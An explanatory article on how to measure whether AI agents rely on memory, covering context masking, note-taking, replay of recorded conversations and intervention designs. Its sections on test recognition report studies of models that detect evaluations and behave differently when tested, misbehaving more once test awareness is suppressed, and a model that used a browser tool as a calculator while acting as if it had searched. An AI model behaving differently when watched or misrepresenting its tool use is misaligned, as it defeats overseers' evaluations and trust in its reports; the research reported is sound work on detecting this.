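The model keeps no state between calls, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Chat programs create continuity by resending the earlier conversation with each new message. Servers often store the activations for text they have already processed, but only to save computation, since the model would compute the same ones again from the same text. Activations can therefore hold a conclusion that the agent never wrote down, but only one that the model could recompute from the text.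 Some models also write hidden reasoning before they reply. If the scaffold keeps that reasoning in the context, a transcript without it is missing part of the agent's memory.

A passive estimate of an agent's memory depends on where the analyst draws the agent's boundary. If the agent is the model alone and its observation is the whole context, its history dependence is zero, because the model has no other access to the past. If the agent includes the scaffold and its observation is only the latest result, its history dependence may be large. In either case, the analyst can't estimate history dependence by counting recurrences, because long texts almost never repeat. But an analyst who can run the model can delete a passage from a recorded context and calculate how much less likely the recorded action becomes. This is an intervention on the context, but it measures only the effect on the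 next action.

### How much a task requires an agent to keep

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) study agents' memory by intervening and by analysing logs. They start by defining a task's *Execution Information Requirement* (EIR), the smallest amount of information about earlier steps that must remain accessible for the agent to finish correctly in every possible case.

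In their example, an agent has been investigating a time-zone bug. It now has to name the file to edit and decide whether the corrected code should return a time with or without a time zone. There are six possible histories. Two of them followed different routes but require the same answer, which is to edit dates.py and return a time with a zone. A third requires the same file but a time without a zone. Altogether, the six histories lead to four different answers, so the agent has to know which of four cases it is in:

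EIR = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Two histories belong to the same group if every allowed continuation of the task requires the same outputs after both. With N groups, the EIR is log₂ N. The states of a Mealy machine follow a similar rule, but they depend on what an agent does, whereas the EIR depends on what a correct agent would have to do. An agent may store far more information than the EIR, or store less and fail. The EIR includes both internal memory and external memory, such as any file or note the agent can consult.

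If an agent needs to remember only the largest of the four-digit numbers seen so far, the EIR is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If it may have to recall any of 16 such numbers by label, the EIR is 16 times as large, about 213 bits. Mehrotra and colleagues divide the EIR by the available storage to get the *information pressure*. If this ratio is above 1, no agent can succeed in every case. At 1 or below, success is possible but still depends on keeping the right information.

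This definition requires exactly one correct output in each situation, but most software bugs have several acceptable fixes. Suppose that fixes a and b work after one history, b and c after another, and a and c after a third. Any two of these histories share a fix that works, but no single fix works for all three, so there is no unique way to group them. A related theory in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases by letting histories share a memory state for a given query if one action is good enough for all of them. Under this rule, deciding whether a given number of memory states is enough becomes NP-complete.

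### Restoring a missing result

Calculating the EIR requires a list of every history and continuation the task allows. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore built LACUNA, a framework that generates artificial tasks. Most tasks have 64 steps, and at each step the agent gives a four-digit result that may depend on earlier ones. In the main experiments, the scaffold clears the context at every step and supplies only the latest results, so the researchers know exactly what the model's context contains.

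In a task called Store–Recall, odd-numbered steps give the agent a number to store, and even-numbered steps ask for one of the last four stored numbers. The context contains the results of the last four steps, which include only two of these numbers. When the task asked for a missing number, the researchers added either nothing, the missing number, or an irrelevant number of the same length. They tested four models on three versions of the task each. They then ran similar tests on two other tasks:

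| Task | Steps scored | Nothing added | Irrelevant value added | Missing result restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store–Recall | Only those with a missing number | 0.113 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Stepwise Maximum | All | 0.642 | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Stepwise Sum | All | 0.410 | 0.444 | 0.934 |

Restoring the missing number in Store–Recall raised accuracy to 100%, but that number is the correct answer, so the models only had to copy it. Adding an irrelevant number gave lower accuracy than adding nothing, probably because the models copied that too. The irrelevant number controls for the length of the added text, but it isn't neutral.

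With nothing added, the models were still right 11.3% of the time, probably because the context sometimes still contained the missing number. An agent's position can retain a trace of a cue in a similar way. The researchers attribute the correct answers to lucky guesses, but a blind guess at a four-digit number succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts. Two of the four visible results are answers to earlier recall questions, and these sometimes repeat the missing number under a different label. If the task chooses among the stored numbers with equal probability, a model that picks one of those two answers at random will be right about 19% of the time, and one that picks any of the four visible results will be right about 9% of the time. Three of the models scored between 14% and 18%, and the fourth scored zero.

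In Stepwise Maximum, the agent must find the largest of several values, including two earlier results. The effect of restoring missing results looks smaller here partly because the score covers all steps, including those with nothing missing. A missing value also makes no difference if one of the visible values is larger.

Stepwise Sum is the most informative test. Each result is the last four digits of the sum of a new number and two of the previous 16 results. The memory had room for 16 results, enough for an information pressure of 1, but it discarded the least recently used result whenever it needed space. Restoring the missing results raised accuracy from 0.410 to 0.934, the same as with a memory that always kept the last 16. The agent still had to add the restored numbers, so restoring them didn't give it the answers.

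On average, a needed result was missing at 13.3 of the 64 steps (21%), but 59% of the answers were wrong. When the researchers checked each answer against the agent's own earlier answers, right or wrong, 79% were correct. Most of the wrong answers were therefore correct sums that used wrong earlier answers. Counting every wrong answer as a memory failure would overestimate how often information was missing by a factor of nearly three.

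An agent can also fail when it has all the information it needs. GPT-4.1 Mini was correct only 4% of the time on Stepwise Sum when it had every necessary result. The comparisons that attribute errors on this task to missing information therefore exclude this model.

A retrieval store doesn't guarantee success either. In Store–Recall, agents scored 1.000 with the memory system Graphiti, 0.996 with Mem0 and 0.370 with Letta. Mehrotra and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking of the products, because the scores also depend on the interface and the model's decisions.

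### Estimating memory demand from logs

Real tasks don't come with a list of what each step requires. VESTIGE, the method Mehrotra and colleagues use for real tasks, estimates this from a finished run. For software tasks, it has four stages:

1. It extracts from the log which files the agent read and wrote, and estimates their length in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process.
2. It links each write to the files that the agent had read since the previous write.
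3. It works backwards from the files changed by the task's reference solution and keeps only the reads and writes connected to them.
4. At each point in the run, it adds up the lengths of the connected file versions that the agent would use later. The highest total is the run's *peak demand*.

Peak demand measures what the agent later used, which may be more or less than the task required. A run that never opens a file from the reference solution scores zero, even if it failed because it never found the right file. In the study's largest set of logs, which covers 67,074 runs by an agent called OpenHands, 43% of runs never opened such a file.

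Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether peak demand predicts failure in 3,592 of the OpenHands runs and found no statistically significant association after adjusting for run length and task difficulty. Each doubling of peak demand multiplied the odds of failure by 1.016 (95% confidence interval 0.992 to 1.041, p = .191).

These runs aren't typical, because they all used the same model and in each one the scaffold had shortened the agent's view of a file, leaving out a line that the reference solution changes. In 2,405 runs, the agent later saw that line before editing the file, and 48.5% of these runs succeeded. In the other 1,187, it did not, and 35.8% succeeded. This comparison is the closest observational counterpart to the restoration tests. But the difference of 12.7 percentage points was no longer detectable after adjusting for differences between tasks (adjusted odds ratio 0.89, 95%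 interval 0.67 to 1.19).

Agents reread files differently in failed and successful runs, based on 4,987 runs by nine models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The difference depended on how many tokens of other material an agent had read since it last read the file. Each time that number doubled, the rate at which failed runs reread files from the reference solution fell by an extra 4.9%, compared with successful runs and with other files (p = .020). The extra drop adds up to about 26% between 500 and 32,000 tokens.

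It's unclear what we can infer about memory from this. An agent that doesn't reread a file may have lost track of it, may still have the text in its context, or may be trying a different solution. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate these cases. When they ended the measurement at each run's last edit, to exclude any aimless activity after it, the result pointed in the same direction but was no longer significant.

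### Why the experiments and the logs differ

The restoration tests show that agents fail when a result they need is missing. The analysis of peak demand examines whether runs that use more material fail more often. Both results can be true, because an agent may need a lot of information and have all of it available. In the SWE-bench Verified runs, the context was 1% to 16% full on average, depending on the model. But a context with plenty of room may still lack information if the scaffold has shortened a file before the agent sees it.

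The adjustment for difficulty may also have hidden a real effect. The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from how often other runs failed at it. If some tasks are hard because they demand a lot of memory, the other runs will have failed for the same reason, and the adjustment will remove the effect the analysis is meant to detect. When the researchers adjusted only for length, the odds ratio was 1.022 and statistically significant (p = .027). The association is small either way. Even at the top of the first interval, an eightfold increase in peak demand would raise the odds of failure by only 13%.

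The comparison of runs with a hidden line is also compatible with the experiments. In Store–Recall, the agent can't reliably give the right answer without the missing number, but a coding agent may be able to infer a hidden line from the surrounding code or fix the bug some other way. The agents also decided whether to look at the file again, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other respects. To find out how much the line matters, a researcher would have to reveal it in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

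The exported logs also don't include the exact context of each call, so the researchers can't rule out that a scaffold summarised or dropped earlier messages without leaving a record. They searched all 72,562 software logs for obvious signs of forgetting and found 77,164 cases where an agent repeated a command and got the same output, without changing any input files in between. The 75 cases they reviewed were all exact repeats, but some were deliberate, such as running a test again to reproduce a bug.

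Transcripts don't always show whether a model noticed that something was missing. In one Stepwise Sum task, GPT-5.6 answered 3090 instead of 6392 without comment. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that it lacked an earlier result but continued. GPT-5.6 may have noticed the gap too and not mentioned it.

### Hiding old observations from coding agents

Researchers can also remove information from the context in real coding tasks. *Observation masking* replaces the result of an old action with a placeholder. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses it to find out when old observations matter. Its placeholder still shows the agent's tool call and its inputs, so the agent can see where to look if it needs the information again.

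Masking old observations often does little harm. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) reports that masking cut the cost of runs with Qwen3-Coder 480B by 52% and improved the proportion of tasks solved by 2.6%. This might suggest that agents hardly use their old observations.

An agent can solve as many tasks without its older observations and still need the information in them, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Context Has a Price*. They gave two models 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and masked all but the ten latest observations. The proportion of tasks solved fell by 0.5 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B and rose by 2.0 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Neither was a measurable change. But Qwen3.6-27B fetched masked material again about twice per run, and its runs were five steps longer. It replaced the lost text by going back to the files, which served as external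 memory. Masking also leaves the agent's own earlier messages in place, and these may repeat what it read.

A shorter context can help an agent for reasons unrelated to memory. For a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, one masking rule raised the share of tasks solved by 7.8 percentage points because fewer runs reached the maximum context length. A change in success therefore reflects both the lost information and the benefit of less text. Replacing old observations with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate these effects. Yang and colleagues used a similar control when they added code to the context instead of removing it. Relevant code reduced the number of reading and searching commands by 18% to 34%, while random code of the same length had no such effect.

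The researchers also compared a calculation from logs with a live experiment. They took recorded runs without masking, applied masking rules to the text while keeping every action the same, and calculated what the runs would then have cost, assuming that text the server had already processed costs a tenth as much as new text. For Qwen3.6-27B in the SWE-agent scaffold, they calculated that two of the rules would save between 14% and 22%. But when they ran the agent with one of these rules, it cost 9.6% more than without masking, because the average run grew from 92 to 116 steps. The logs recorded what the agent did when it could see its old observations, so they couldn't show how it would act without them.

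### Switching notes on and off during training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, make the intervention part of training. Their agent operates phone apps and can keep structured notes that list the items it has to process and mark each one as remaining, finished or skipped. For every training task, half of the attempts have access to the notes and half do not, and all begin from the same starting point. The reward for an attempt is

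R = V − α z ρ

where V is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, z is 1 if the notes are available and 0 otherwise, ρ is the share of steps on which the agent writes notes, and α sets their cost. Attempts with notes therefore earn more on average only if the notes improve success by more than they cost.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on two sets of phone tasks:

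| Task set and measure | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Notes switched on and off |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, tasks completed | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| AndroidWorld, tasks on which the agent used notes | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| MobileWorld, tasks completed | 20.7% | 23.3% |
| MobileWorld, tasks on which the agent used notes | 44.7% | 30.1% |

The agent trained with the intervention used notes on about a third fewer tasks but completed slightly more tasks. Frequent note-taking in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that an agent needs its notes.

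Erasing a memory that an agent has always had puts the agent in an unfamiliar condition, as with the robot controller that failed every time its memory was set to zero. Liu and colleagues' design avoids this problem because their agent practises both with and without notes. But the agent's earlier observations, actions and reasoning remain available in both conditions, so the comparison measures only what the notes add to this history. That addition may be small even if the agent depends heavily on its past.

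### Choices that a model has not stated

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 language models from 2024 and early 2025 could think of a number and keep it the same until they revealed it, as a person would be expected to. Each trial contained a request to think of a number from 1 to 10, a fixed reply confirming that the model had done so, and a question asking whether it was a particular number, such as 7. The researchers ran 200 separate trials for each number.

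If a model has settled on a number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering "yes" for the ten numbers must add up to 1. The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, because they answered "no" for nearly every number.

A total close to 1 doesn't show that a model has chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, saying yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. A group of people would naturally produce a spread like this because they would choose different numbers. But GPT-4o writes no hidden reasoning, so the text before the question was the same in every trial, and the activations were therefore essentially the same too. If they had contained a definite choice of 7, the model should have said yes to 7 nearly every time. It seems instead to have judged how plausible each number was when it was asked.

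A model that always said yes to 7 and no to everything else would pass, but it might have no stored choice, only a tendency to answer that way. An analyst can't tell a stored choice from a tendency by behaviour alone, and would have to examine or change the model's activations.

Huang and colleagues also asked models to choose one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of 200 trials. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of a stored choice, and they tested the explanation by telling the model at every step which object it had chosen:

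| Information supplied | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Correct rankings of the objects | 3.0% |
| The chosen object | 21.0% |
| Both | 27.5% |

Supplying the object helped, especially when the model also had the rankings. But even with both, the model contradicted itself in 72.5% of trials, so the missing choice can't be the only cause of its errors.

In their last test, the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to copy, move and remove them. If it does this correctly, the last remaining number matches one it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, most models gave matching numbers in fewer than 6% of 150 trials, and the best in 26%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, succeeded every time. The model's earlier replies followed a fixed script, so R1 could choose four numbers when the final question arrived and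 then work through all the instructions in writing. In a transcript without this reasoning, R1 would appear to have remembered its numbers from the start.

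## The cost of intervening, and designs in between

An intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit the same record, but it also disturbs the agent. Whether the disturbance matters depends on the agent and on what the analyst wants to know. Several designs fall between passive observation and intervention. They disturb the agent less than a full intervention does, but each requires an additional assumption.

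### The case for leaving the agent alone

Only natural behaviour shows what an agent does in use. Suppose a company wants to know how often a delivery robot relies on its memory in a normal week. The answer depends on the situations the robot meets, so an experimenter who creates those situations also changes the answer. A push test can show that the robot is able to remember a cue, but not how often it needs to in a normal week.

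Some agents can't be rerun. Déletang and colleagues mention agents that act in the real world, where no realistic simulation exists, and proprietary systems that an analyst may use only in limited ways. They work through a case with a single run, in which an unknown agent took a red reward from a room behind one of two gates. The analyst wants to know what it would have taken if the other gate had been open. The researchers trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and calculated a probability of 0.992 that the unknown agent would still have taken red. The calculation assumes that the unknown agent is one of those two types, and nobody can check the answer without a second run.

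Disturbing an agent can also be dangerous. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm a test is meant to forecast, such as a leak of sensitive information.

Finally, a test can change the behaviour it measures. Let E be 1 during a test and 0 in ordinary use. A push test in the maze estimates

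P(T = l | do(P = r), F = g, E = 1)

but an analyst who wants to predict ordinary use needs the same probability with E = 0. Choosing the agent's position at random breaks the link between position and cue, but it leaves E at 1 in every run. If the agent responds to signs of a test, the two probabilities can differ.

### Language models that recognise tests

Many language models can tell tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from ordinary use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Counting ties as half, a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one between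 76% and 89% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Most of these questions mention evaluation, which may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested. This wouldn't change the ranking if it raised every score equally, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect ambiguous transcripts more. They also found that 11.25% of the variation in the scores of ordinary transcripts came from which model had written them. Every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like ordinary use. Models that seem to recognize tests may therefore be responding partly to writing style.

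Williams and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as a test or ordinary traffic. It labeled 5.38% of ordinary conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the ordinary conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

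More realistic tests are harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated coding sessions with logs of the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding agent. The simulation used tasks summarised from those logs, so both sets contained the same kinds of task. When models had to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But the models could still recognise scenarios that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the task itself was a clue. Across these scenarios, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

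Several experiments suggest that recognising a test can change what a model does. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed the internal states of three open models to strengthen or weaken their awareness of a test, and the effect on behaviour differed between models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weakening internal features connected with fake or suspicious content made the model talk less about being tested and misbehave more.

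A log may not show that a model has recognised a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned in training to add type hints (Python annotations) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the models' written reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. Two models still used type hints more often in tests, with gaps of 7.0% and 65.3%.

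Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed the internal activations of six open models. Given a test prompt and an ordinary prompt, the probe at each model's best layer scored the test prompt above the ordinary one more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts showed no sign of awareness of being tested. Among the test prompts, the probe's score predicted such signs little or no better than a random direction did. But the probe may not detect awareness at all. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes of this kind respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts.

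None of these studies measured memory, so they show a risk to memory tests rather than a known error. A model that suspects a test might take fuller notes or reread files more carefully than usual. A randomised comparison within the test would still show whether the notes help under those conditions, as long as both groups of runs look equally like tests, but it might not show how much they help in ordinary use. This is less of a problem for a maze agent, because nothing in its training distinguishes tests from use, and the push can affect it only through what it observes afterwards.

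### Why a record is not safer to interpret

Passive observation avoids disturbing the agent, but it doesn't prevent errors in interpreting the record. The record can omit a common cause, contain a slow drift, or lack the one combination of cue and position that matters.

Records of ordinary use also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's policy. Williams and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in various ways. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. But OpenAI updated the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation, during those periods, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users. An analyst who combined such records to estimate memory could mistake a change in instructions for an effect of history.

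Natural behaviour is also a poor guide once the agent's circumstances change. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the type of floor always indicated which side held the reward, and it reached the reward in about 99% of runs. The researchers then decided at random whether to switch the reward to the other side, without changing the floor, and the agent's success rate fell to about half. It was following the floor, so it generally found the reward only when the two still matched. A forecast based on the original mazes would be correct for those mazes but wrong for any maze where the floor and reward don't match.

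The case for passive observation is therefore strongest for measuring how often something happens in current use, and weak for explaining why it happens or predicting what would happen after a change.

### Randomness the agent already has

Some agents occasionally act at random, which gives the analyst small experiments without having to intervene. The Deep Q-Networks that Dann and colleagues recorded took a random action on 5% of steps. If the log marks those steps, the analyst can compare what the agent does after a random move to the left and after a random move to the right. The agent's history did not influence the choice, so any later difference is an effect of the move.

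If the log doesn't mark which actions were random, the analyst has to work out which action the network would otherwise have taken. With 18 actions, a random action will differ from it 17 times out of 18. Whether or not the log marks them, the method assumes that the random number affected only that action. The method is also limited to what one action can change. For example, a single step to the side rarely takes an agent from one wall of a wide corridor to the other.

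Language models draw each token at random from a set of probabilities, so an analyst can run the same context many times and get different continuations. Suppose an agent saves a note in some of these runs. Comparing later success with and without a note would be a mistake, because the text before the note also varies. In some runs the model may write that the task is long, which could make it both more careful and more likely to take notes. The comparison is fair only between runs that are identical up to the token where one begins a note and the other does not. Everything after that point can differ, including the note itself, so the comparison measures the effect of starting to write a note.

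### Waiting for the agent to stray

An agent sometimes reaches an unusual position by itself. In the floor-memory experiment, the LSTM agent was on the side that didn't match its cue in 1.6% of grass runs. An analyst could wait for these runs and see where the agent ends up.

| Design | Grass runs needed for 100 cases at the opposite wall |
|---|---|
| Wait for strays | 100 / 0.016 = 6,250 |
| Push half the runs to the opposite wall | 200 |
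| Push half the runs to a randomly chosen wall | about 400 |
| Save each run midway and replay it with a push | 100, plus 100 replays |

The figure for strays is very uncertain. The 1.6% estimate probably comes from about 250 runs, in which case it is based on only three strays. The true rate could then be from 0.25% to 3.5%, and the number of runs needed from about 2,900 to 40,000. After sand, the agent may not have strayed at all.

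Strays may also be unrepresentative, because whatever made the agent stray may also affect its turn. For example, an agent might always turn according to its memory but misread the cue in 1% of runs. In those runs it walks along the wrong wall and then turns the wrong way. In another 0.6% of runs, a random action carries it to the wrong wall, but it still turns the correct way. A record of 10,000 runs would contain 160 strays, and in 100 of them the agent would turn toward the wall it had strayed to. The analyst might conclude that the agent usually follows the wall. But if the analyst pushed it to the opposite wall in randomly chosen runs, it would turn correctly 99% of the time.

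Strays can also differ from pushes in position. Many strays will be just past the middle of the corridor, where the agent can't see the opposite wall. An analyst who uses strays should therefore record the exact tile of each one, look for what preceded it, and treat strays that follow a known random action as the best evidence.

Accidental differences between runs can also show which steps an agent doesn't need. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) compares two to ten successful runs of a computer-using agent. If a loading screen appears in some runs but not others, the method marks it as optional. The same reasoning could show that an agent can succeed without rereading its notes. Comparing runs this way can't establish that a step is necessary, because a step that occurs in 80% of successful runs will appear in all of three recorded runs about half the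 time.

### Small changes within the natural range

An analyst who can intervene may choose changes close to what the agent already encounters. In the maze, this means moving the agent only to tiles it sometimes visits after either cue, so the record also contains unpushed runs through those tiles. If pushed and unpushed runs with the same cue end differently, the push has probably changed something besides position, or the unpushed runs were unusual for one of the reasons that make strays misleading.

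Déletang and colleagues note that forcing an agent to take a step it would never take creates a new branch, and the analyst needs separate data for that branch. A small change often avoids this, and it also lowers the risk of putting the network in an internal state it never reaches by itself.

But a small change may not create a situation where the explanations predict different behavior. An agent moved one tile along the left wall can still see that wall, so it will act the same whether it remembers the cue or relies on the wall. The method assumes that the natural range includes a case where the predictions differ. If it doesn't, the analyst has to either make a larger change or leave the question unanswered.

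### Replaying from a saved point

With a simulator, an analyst can save a run partway through, change one thing and continue from there. The analyst can then compare the changed run with the original, since the two are identical up to the saved point. For this to work, the saved state must include everything in the agent and its environment that affects what happens next. The analyst can test this by replaying runs without changes and checking that they end as they did originally or, if chance plays a part, that each outcome occurs as often as before.

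Williams and colleagues applied replay to recorded ChatGPT conversations. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four periods between August 2025 and March 2026 to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The design also suits the study of memory, because it keeps a naturally occurring history fixed and changes what responds to it. It also avoids most signs of a test. On three measures of test awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic.

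When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It was less useful when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, it did better in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rate would continue, and it was no better on average.

Replay's largest error concerned a model's habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own recorded conversations, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay itself rather than from a change in users' conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the replay itself. Without that source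 of error, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

Tools make replay harder because their results depend on files, websites and other things outside the conversation. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' results. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

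Replay can't supply situations that the record lacks. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Replay also poses a problem for measuring memory, because a new model that continues an old model's conversation didn't write the earlier messages and notes. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original author remained even when another model had rewritten the last nine messages. Such a replay measures how the new model uses the old model's history, which may differ from how it uses its own.

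An analyst who can rewind also has to decide in advance which attempts count. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, a language model ran each scenario and could return to an earlier point if the tested model refused or became suspicious. If the tested model voiced suspicion on the first two of three branches but not on the last, the result is "no" when only the last branch counts, "yes" when any branch counts, and two-thirds when the branches are averaged. The researchers report all three measures. The choice of measure can change the result of a memory test. An agent that turns left or right at random will turn the correct way at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time, so an analyst who rewinds after each failure and reports only the last branch could wrongly conclude that the agent has memory.

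### An order of work

These considerations suggest the following order:

1. State the question. Decide what counts as the agent, and whether the aim is to find out if the past matters, how many memory states the policy needs, where the information is, or what the agent stores without using.
2. Estimate history dependence from records of ordinary behaviour. If it is clearly above zero, the log contains everything the agent observes, and no hidden condition persists from step to step, the agent has memory. Someone who only wanted to know that can stop here. An estimate of zero does not show that memory is absent.
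3. List the rival explanations, such as a trace in the surroundings, a drifting condition, or something the agent could see that the log omits. Write down what each predicts for every intervention under consideration.
4. Choose the least disruptive intervention for which the predictions differ. Use natural randomness or a replay if either will do.
5. Check that the intervention left other abilities intact. Include runs with a sham change, such as a push that returns the agent to the same tile, and measure performance on something that doesn't require memory.

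Déletang and colleagues first probe the agent with interventions, which helps them decide what questions to ask, and only then write down a causal model. That makes sense in a simulator, where interventions are easy. With a robot or an animal, it is easier to look for ideas in recorded behavior. In either case, the runs that suggested an explanation shouldn't also be used to test it.

A single well-chosen intervention can help even if it doesn't settle the question. In another experiment, two agents step left or right together, and one leads while the other usually copies it. Observation leaves the odds of which one leads exactly even, however long it continues. The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. If the blue agent stepped right, the probability that blue was the leader rose to 0.82, and if it stepped left, the probability fell to 0.36. Repeating the test would make the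 answer nearly certain.

The check on other abilities is easy to neglect. Heidari and colleagues pushed models' internal states in the direction that their probe associated with tests, and the models then talked more about being tested. But at high strengths, one of the four models sometimes returned empty replies, which the researchers excluded from their averages. If a memory test had counted those empty replies as wrong answers, the model's failure to respond would have looked like memory loss.

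### What to report

Whatever the method, a reader needs to know what counted as the agent, whether it was still learning, and how many independent runs there were. The rest depends on the method:

| Method | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Estimate from a record | What the log omits; how the analyst turned observations into symbols; how often contexts recur; the estimator and the shuffling test; any change in conditions during recording |
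| Natural randomness or strays | How the analyst identified the cases; how many there were; what preceded them; how they differ from other runs |
| Change to the surroundings | Which carriers changed and which did not; how and when the analyst chose the new value; the outcome after each cue; the result of a sham change |
| Change to the internal state | Which variables changed; where the new values came from; how far they lie from natural states; the effect of an equally large random change |
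| Replay | What the saved state contains; whether unchanged replays match the record; how many steps the agent takes after the saved point; which branches count |

A report on a language model should also give the share of test runs in which the model mentions a test and the share that a separate model classifies as tests, along with the same two figures for ordinary use.

### One agent from start to finish

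Suppose a company has a language-model agent that writes sales reports. In the first message, the user says whether dates should start with the day or the month. About 30 steps later, the agent opens its draft and writes a summary. To save money, the company wants to delete the first message after 20 steps, so it needs to know where the agent gets the date format when it writes the summary. The company counts the model and its scaffold together as the agent, and the draft as the current observation. The figures in this example are invented.

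The company has records of 2,000 tasks, half requesting each format. The summary uses the requested format in 98% of them and the draft in 99%, so once the analyst knows the draft's format, the request can add at most 0.08 bits of information about the summary's format. The estimated amount is 0.014 bits. Shuffling summaries among tasks with the same draft format gives only about 0.001 bits, so the draft's format doesn't fully explain the summary's. In the 20 tasks where the draft has the wrong format, the summary follows the request 8 times. But in most of these tasks the user had pasted in a table with the other format, so they may not be typical.

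The logs contain no notes, so two explanations remain for the extra dependence. The agent may look back at the first message, which is still in its context, or it may infer the date format from British spelling in later messages, since users who want the day first also tend to use that spelling.

The analysts choose 200 tasks at random and replay each four times from just before the summary. They set the format in the request and the format in the draft independently, and leave the user's spelling alone:

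| Request | Draft | Summaries in the user's original format |
|---|---|---|
| Original format | Original format | 197 of 200 |
| Original format | Other format | 62 of 200 |
| Other format | Original format | 136 of 200 |
| Other format | Other format | 4 of 200 |

Changing only the draft shifts the result by about 67 percentage points, and changing only the request shifts it by about 30, so the agent uses both. Spelling has no visible effect when the request and the draft agree. The summary follows them in 196 of 200 replays, even when the spelling points the other way. When the two formats are set independently, the request provides about 0.14 bits of information about the summary once the draft is known, ten times the estimate from the record.

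The analysts then test the plan itself by deleting the request and leaving the draft as it was. The format is right in 195 of 200 replays. When both formats are unchanged, it is right in 98.5% of replays, close to the 98% in the record. The sales totals in the summaries are correct in 191 to 193 of 200 replays under every condition, so the changes haven't damaged the agent's other work. A separate model classifies 6% of the recorded transcripts and 7% of the replayed ones as tests.

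The company can delete the first message from tasks like these with little loss. It should keep the message if the draft contains no dates, because the analysts didn't replay any such tasks and the message may then be the only place the agent can find the format.
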